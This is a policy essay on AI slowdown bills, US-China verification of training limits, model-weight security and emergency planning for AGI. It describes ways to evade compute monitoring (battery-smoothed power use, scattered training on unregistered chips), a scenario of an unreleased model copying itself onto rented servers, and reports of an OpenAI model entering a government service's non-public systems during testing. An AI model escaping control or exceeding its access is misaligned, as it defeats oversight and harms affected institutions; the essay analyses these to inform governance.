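The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that would supply nearly everything a joint slowdown needs. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies keep to limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill leaves the regulator to choose among compute, capability and the other quantities,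 which is probably wise, since the best measure may change within a year. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, which Tan's model of the race suggests would make them more careful.

The bill's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown more than 20-fold by then.

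When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in place, and none of the three bills would now override them. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The change made the bill more attractive to supporters of strong regulation but may have lost it Republican votes.

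Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A year of the higher fine comes to $7.3 billion, about 9% of what Anthropic raised when it went public, so a company that thought it was about to win the race might choose to pay. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

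At the other extreme, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The government could break up companies that disobeyed and send their executives to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Those penalties would deter companies, but prosecutors would have to prove that a system exceeded the human brain in most functions, and experts can't agree on a test for AGI.

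Any of these bills would have trouble becoming law. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

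But some Republicans are interested. John Thune, who led the Senate's Republican majority, negotiated in the fall over a bill that would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions, and the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supports a kill switch. Another serious incident could persuade more of them. A narrow law on testing and emergency shutdowns seems much more likely than a speed limit.

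### Laws already in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists them among the laws that the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The states may face federal challenges because in December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they considered onerous.

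The European Union's AI Act is tougher. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and can require them to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. However, a company in California could still use a withdrawn model to build its next one.

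SB 53 and the AI Act don't limit how fast a company develops AI, but they could help companies slow down together because they give officials a legal right to information that a joint limit would depend on. Some of that information may be of little use, though. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy, and he worries that companies will submit one document for the law and follow a different one. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game.

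### Would limits protect the leaders?

Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to make everyone adopt practices Anthropic already has, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Compliance costs do tend to favor large companies, because evaluators, audits and risk reports cost about the same whether a company has 200 customers or 200 million.

The bills partly deal with this by exempting smaller companies. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the Act applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A limit on capability would hurt the leaders most. If every company had to stop at the same perplexity score, the one in front would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. So the objection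 is weak against a limit on capability, though it is strong against expensive paperwork.

Rules meant to break up the industry's power could accidentally entrench it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies hold federal charters, as national banks do, and that no company own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. A successful startup might wait years for a vote while its established rivals carried on.

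### Is pacing too weak?

Casar thinks that slowing down is not enough and that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, delaying it by a year doesn't help unless someone uses that year to learn how.

Amodei's waiting period is a modest rule that could slow companies considerably. Suppose a company would otherwise put a much better model to work on its research every four months. If the rule adds the full 60 to 90 days to each cycle, a cycle takes six or seven months, and the company goes about a third to two-fifths slower. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the rule would stretch it to three or four, cutting the pace by two-thirds or more. The rule therefore slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest. But it doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, so a company could save up its improvements for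 one large jump. Preventing that would also require a limit on capability, which is roughly what Amodei's fifth principle provides.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz complains that this doesn't answer the harder question of whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Casar disagree mainly about what is feasible. Otherwise, he has to defend his belief that companies can build superintelligence safely, which Mowshowitz doesn't think he has done.

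### Would it give China the lead?

The limits in these proposals would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The American lead is about half a year. If each waiting period delayed American companies by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies kept their present pace, two or three waiting periods would use up the lead.

That is probably too pessimistic. Amodei's rule would let a company sell its new model during the wait, but not use it to build a successor. Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat, because they depend on distilling American models and copying American methods. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chips and export controls to preserve it.

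The objection still applies to a long slowdown. As Chinese companies caught up, they would have less left to copy, and their progress would depend more on their own research. American companies could probably slow down by a few months without losing the lead. A much longer slowdown would require either tighter controls on China's access to chips or China's agreement.

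## Could rival governments agree on limits and check them?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down. They could probably verify a limit on large training runs fairly well for a few years, because such runs need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Better algorithms would make the checks less reliable over time. For now, the bigger obstacle is that the United States wants to keep its lead and China doesn't want to be kept behind.

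### What the two governments have agreed

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He also expected to base the guardrails on American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", an approach Beijing would not describe as a negotiation between equals.

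The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held another dialogue in September 2026, the first as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night, however, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

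Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

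The Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

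### Does the incident channel work?

By early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating. A week after the White House announced it, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that Washington still planned to propose a notification system, so the September agreement had probably settled little more than the principle of having one. Bessent gave a speech about the channel on November 10 but did not say whether it was running, VOA noted. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

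Christopher LaRoche warns, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. Without an agreed definition, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

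The American and Chinese militaries held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in early November and another on unsafe encounters at sea later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But they have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. A channel for AI incidents may well take longer, because it has fewer precedents and the vocabulary is less settled.

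The next AI dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but neither government seems to have published a result. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, Sky News Arabia (2026) reports. The summit is unlikely to produce a global limit, since the host has asked the group not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

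### Why neither side has accepted a slowdown

American officials mostly say that slowing down would let China win. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he said the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

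The administration also objects to global rules in principle. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. However, Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible if Trump will accept a deal between two leaders but not an international body. They would still rule out most proposed treaties.

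Beijing talks more warmly about cooperation. Its spokesperson said in September that China was willing to continue its dialogue with the US (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), and in July Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". But the cooperation Xi describes is mostly sharing open-source AI with developing countries, which would spread the technology faster.

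China's main complaint is about American chip policy. On December 1 its commerce ministry accused Washington of restricting remote access to computing power in order to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). Chinese officials could easily see pacing as part of the same policy, because Amodei's version of pacing combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. American companies would therefore slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

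Two governments that both wanted a limit would still have to agree on what counts as an equal one. Barring both countries from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would remove much of the benefit the United States gets from having more chips. Halving both countries' compute would preserve the American advantage, and China would have to accept that in a treaty. The naval powers faced the same problem in 1922, when Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan resented the ratio and left the system in 1936.

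Verification can't solve this problem, but it could address Bessent's argument that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't". If American inspectors could confirm that China had paused, he would need a different argument for continuing the race.

### What inspectors could count

A trained model fits on a few hard drives, so searching for hidden models would be hopeless. Training is much easier to find. The number of operations in a training run is

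*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is each chip's top speed, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and *t* is the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that is common in training. The table assumes a 100-day run at 40% of top speed, with 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

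| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

The run in the last row would be hard to hide because it needs the output of a medium-sized power station. The run in the first row would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer chips are faster and use less power for the same work, so all of these runs are getting easier to hide.

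There are four main ways to check a limit on training:

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing chips, and how much compute each country has | Chips sold before it began or made in secret, and what any chip is doing | Simple to design, but no international registry exists |
| On-site inspection | Extra chips at declared sites, and perhaps undeclared training | Secret sites | Arms control has precedents, but nobody has agreed on rules for AI |
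| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centers, often during construction | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing | In use now |
| Chips that report their use | Where chips are, how many work together and perhaps what they train | Older chips, and chips whose owner has tampered with them | Location checks exist, but secure reports on training are still research |

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so inspectors could keep a registry that recorded each chip when it was made and tracked each sale. They could then visit randomly chosen data centers to check that the chips were there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in much the same way. But small errors would matter. If the world had ten million H100s and a registry accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could carry out a training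 run of more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. China would also have to open Huawei's chip factories to inspectors while it is trying to protect that industry from American pressure.

On-site inspectors could check a random sample of servers rather than every chip. If 1% of servers are being used to break the rules, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, if the share is *f* and inspectors check *n* servers, the chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Inspectors would struggle to tell what a server is being used for without seeing its owner's secrets, and no American company would let Chinese officials read its training code.

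Yonadav Shavit suggested a way around this in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code derived from the model it was training that reveals nothing about the model. The developer would later have to produce a record of its training that accounted for the fingerprints. Inspectors would rerun a few random stretches of the training, perhaps on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. A secret training run would leave fingerprints that matched no declared run. The idea is sound, but it needs chips that their owner can't alter and a computer that two hostile governments both trust.

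Satellite images already show the cooling equipment, substations and construction work around large data centers, and Epoch AI uses them along with building permits to track the biggest ones. Power use can also reveal something about what the computers are doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while a data center that serves customers is busiest when its customers are awake. A cheater could use batteries to smooth out the pattern. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers. American companies now rely heavily on such methods, so a monitor that can only spot conventional training would miss a great deal of their training.

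Chips can also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Nvidia has developed optional location software. A 2024 RAND paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes a further restriction: chips that could connect only to a fixed group of others, which would stop anyone from assembling them into a large cluster. China is unlikely to welcome either measure. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold there, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Both governments would need to inspect the design, and a state with a good laboratory and several years might still break a chip's protections.

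Workers could reveal a secret AI project that monitoring of computers misses. If 2,000 people work on the project and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider, there is an 86% chance that someone will tell within a year. The chance is probably lower in a country that punishes leaks severely, and it will also be lower if the project uses AI for more of its research and so needs fewer people.

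### Better algorithms and scattered training

The main weakness of all these methods is that they measure compute, and developers keep learning to do more with less of it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could stay within a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations and train a model that would have needed 64 times as much compute when the limit was set. To hold models to the original level of capability, governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which 450 H100s could perform in 100 days.

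Epoch's range was five to 14 months per halving, which over four years means a gain of nearly 800 times at the fast end and about 11 times at the slow end. A limit on compute might also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need large experiments to test their ideas. But AI now helps with that search. A model can also become more useful by spending longer on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

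Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need fast connections and usually sit close together. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. It cut communication 500-fold in a small experiment. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a related method to train a ten-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. Frontier models are far larger, but companies already link big data centers, so outsiders can't be sure how far the method now scales.

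A training run of 10²⁶ operations split among 100 sites would need about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts at each site, if it lost no efficiency. Satellites would have little chance of finding the run, but a chip registry would still have a good chance, because the developer would need just as many chips as at a single site. Scattered training is therefore a reason to rely more on counting chips and less on looking for buildings.

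Several imperfect methods of catching a cheater can all fail for the same reason, so combining them helps less than it would if they were independent. Four independent methods, each with a 50% chance of catching a cheater, would miss one only about 6% of the time. But a government that used unregistered chips at small, scattered sites would escape the registry, the inspectors and the satellites at once.

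Verification can be imperfect as long as it is fast enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gains much. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. The methods above could give enough warning if superintelligence needs a huge training run and several months of further work, but not if it needs only one clever idea and 500 chips.

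### What kind of agreement?

An agreement to report AI incidents to each other is the easiest to reach because it requires no inspectors and slows neither side down much. Each side decides what to report, so the agreement works only when both want the other to know. They often would, because a government whose AI has accidentally broken into its rival's computers has good reason to tell its rival that it was an accident.

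Shared testing would go a little further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the plans did not mention testing.

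Some tests would be risky to share, since a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains clues about how to build one. Kyle Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Shared tests wouldn't slow anyone down, but they would give the two countries a common way to measure what their models can do, which any limit on capability would require.

A cap on training would be the first agreement on this list that really slowed development. It could apply to each run, which would favor China, or to a country's total compute, which could preserve the American lead, depending on how the two sides set the totals. They would have to lower the cap regularly as algorithms improved, or replace it with a limit on capability. A short cap seems most realistic. Checking a six-month agreement to start no training run above a certain size would take little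 more than satellites, a few inspectors and rough chip counts. Neither side could gain much by cheating in that time unless AI was advancing extremely quickly.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton was among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 others followed. The statement includes no method for enforcing a ban or measuring scientific agreement.

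A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a month later does cover enforcement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (the first row of the table above) and moves all but the smallest groups of AI chips to monitored sites. The cutoff for monitoring is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would need about five years to complete a banned run. The researchers set the limits this low because they expect algorithms to improve, and they would ban some AI research for the same reason.

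A prohibition avoids the argument over ratios because neither side may build the technology. But research is much harder to monitor than data centers, and states have broken such bans before. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The draft treaty's inspections would make secret training harder, but a small group of researchers with a good idea would leave few traces. Governments might then fall back on dangerous threats of sabotage.

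Finally, the two countries could build AGI together. If both had access to the result, they would have less reason to race or cut corners. However, either partner could copy the model and leave. They would also have to stop anyone else from building AGI, so a joint project would need as much verification as a ban. The United States proposed something similar in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the inspections were in place. A country behind in AI could likewise object that it would have to give up its program before the leader gave up anything.

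### What could other countries do?

A few countries have great influence because they make things that both powers need. ASML, a company in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies important equipment and materials. Together, these four countries could register every chip at its source. They would be slow to do this without American approval, since they all depend to some extent on the United States for their security.

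Countries that host data centers could require operators to report large training runs. This would matter most in places such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented American chips. If such countries stayed outside an agreement, companies could move forbidden training there. They could move only a limited amount at first, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Among the large AI computing clusters it had data on in 2025, Epoch AI put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%.

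Large markets have some leverage too. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, and if a few other big economies adopted the same rule, reckless development could become less profitable. India might not join them. It has become one of the world's largest users of AI, but it prefers flexible rules that countries adapt to their own needs over strict international ones, according to The Daily Jagran.

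The United States and China might refuse to let each other into their data centers but accept inspectors from a smaller country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, which could also host the computer for checking training records. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel has no power to inspect anyone. Other governments can train inspectors and test these methods in their own data centers before the two powers agree to anything. This would shorten the delay if the two powers ever wanted a limit quickly, perhaps after a serious accident.

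## What would have to be prepared if AGI were a few years away?

If AGI were to arrive by the end of 2029, governments and companies would have about three years to prepare. That is probably long enough to write emergency plans, hire experts and arrange help for people who lose their jobs. It is barely long enough to protect AI models from the best state hackers, and too short to replace all the encryption that AI and quantum computers may one day break.

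The lead times below assume that work starts now. Those for model security and encryption follow published targets, and the others are rough judgments.

| Task | Slowest part | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the companies have built | Hiring experts and giving them legal access | 1 to 2 years |
| Protecting models from theft | Secure buildings and redesigned chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Planning for an AI emergency | Passing a law that lets officials act | 1 to 2 years |
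| Defending against cyber and biological attack | Replacing vulnerable encryption | 4 years |
| Supporting people who lose work | Building the systems that pay a new benefit | Weeks for one-off payments, years for a new program |
| Preventing a seizure of power | Agreeing on limits before anyone knows who will benefit | Unknown |

### Why not leave it to the AI?

One could argue that alignment is the only preparation worth making, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over despite any other preparations, and an aligned one could solve the other problems better than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that some problems can be left to aligned superintelligence. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster.

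But some problems will arrive before an AI that can solve them. A small group might use a moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and the group would then control the more advanced AI that could have undone the coup. Other problems take a long time to solve, however good the advice is, because solving them involves negotiating treaties, training people or replacing leaders. In November 2028 American voters will choose the president who would be in office if AGI arrived during 2029.

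MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning everything and the United States has an 80% chance. They could agree now that, whoever wins, China will get 20% and the United States 80%. Both gain from this if each values its share by the square root of its size, so that the first tenth matters more than the last. China then values a guaranteed 20% at 0.45 and the gamble at 0.20, while the United States values a guaranteed 80% at 0.89 and the gamble at 0.80. The agreement would have to be binding, because the winner would have no selfish reason to share, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this would be very hard to achieve.

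The case for urgency assumes that AI will fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. If progress speeds up much less than that, governments can leave more of the preparation until later.

### What does the government know?

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months and a company uses a new model in-house for four months before releasing it, officials who see only released models will think the horizon is half its real length.

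The US government's testing body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly equipped to find out more. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its whole budget would pay about 25 people at the $400,000 Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will politicize their findings, while others hope it will bring more money.

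Besides money, the obstacles to hiring include slow procedures and rules that make officials sell their investments, according to Mahmood (2026) in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Mahmood proposes a part-time reserve of technologists and a special hiring authority for AI experts.

Experts would also need access to the models. CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The federal government has no comparable legal right, and a company's own summary is a poor substitute for testing the model.

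### Protecting models from theft

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for a model's weights. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
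| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Most frontier companies seem to be at about SL2 or SL3. A member of a task force on SL5 gave a similar estimate in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, but no company publishes its level.

The task force's draft standard shows how much work remains. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, inside "weight enclaves" that run only approved software. Physical limits on the cables would stop anyone from sending a model out quickly.

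Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and the only cable out of its enclave carries 100,000 bits a second. A thief would need two and a half years to copy the model. But the same cable could carry only about 3,000 tokens of text a second, far too few to serve millions of customers. The design mainly suits a company that uses its best model in-house to automate AI research, a primary use the task force has in mind.

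The buildings and chips will take longest. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on another processor to keep a model's data isolated, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with them. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask chipmakers for them while the chips are still being designed. The task force wants the slow parts ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

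Some problems have no solution yet. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Large data transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted drives, which might make training a model across several sites impractical. IFP has proposed a national program to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

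Even SL5 might not protect a company's ideas. RAND notes that discoveries about how to build AI are harder to protect than weights, because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee who had allegedly hidden a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Such a device could capture a description of a new training method.

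### Planning for an emergency

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers to show that a government can work out what it would need in an emergency without predicting when one will happen. In this example, somebody has to notice the copying, and one agency has to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down.

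Some US laws already require companies to report AI incidents, but the country has made few other preparations. No federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, according to The Future Society. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI has already gained significant resources. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by two federal officials (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), was still "sketching the problem space".

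The White House's Super Intelligence Force is working on incident reporting and response. Jay Clayton, who leads it, cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force is considering mandatory reporting, and its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

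The government can already act quickly without a plan, but it may not act well. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) calls the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 "chaotic". A law could set out in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. While Congress considers such powers, officials can write and rehearse a plan.

China has made more progress on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A mention in a plan doesn't show readiness, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also looks for agreed coordination between agencies, exercises and experience with real incidents.

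Rehearsals matter because a response may fail if one part is missing. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as mobilizing institutions and containing a deployed model. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be 28%. The ratings also suggest that existing institutions could help more in a cyber or biological crisis than in a loss of control. These results are preliminary, since the study covered 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

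### Defending against cyber and biological attack

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The government doesn't think the discoveries pose an immediate and widespread threat, and has not said which systems they affect, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). It wants organizations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which should also resist future quantum computers. American and British officials have set a target of early 2031 for the upgrade, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

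That may be too late for some secrets, because spies can collect encrypted data now and read it when they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how long it must stay secret, *y* is how long the upgrade will take and *z* is how long the old encryption will last. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs four years to upgrade, the old encryption has to last 14 years.

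The new post-quantum encryption may need replacing too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic recently found a theoretical method that quantum computers could use against it. Organizations would therefore be wise to build systems that let them easily swap one kind of encryption for another.

Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived extraordinarily fast, but regulators authorized them about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. He also points out that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they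 would accept.

Other defenses are quicker to set up. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, test wastewater for new diseases and require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. Some countries and companies already do these things, but coverage is uneven, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Early detection would help a great deal because, if infections double every three days, an outbreak found ten days sooner is about a tenth of the size.

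### Supporting people who lose work

It isn't yet clear how many jobs AI is eliminating. Using American payroll data, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American labor market as a whole.

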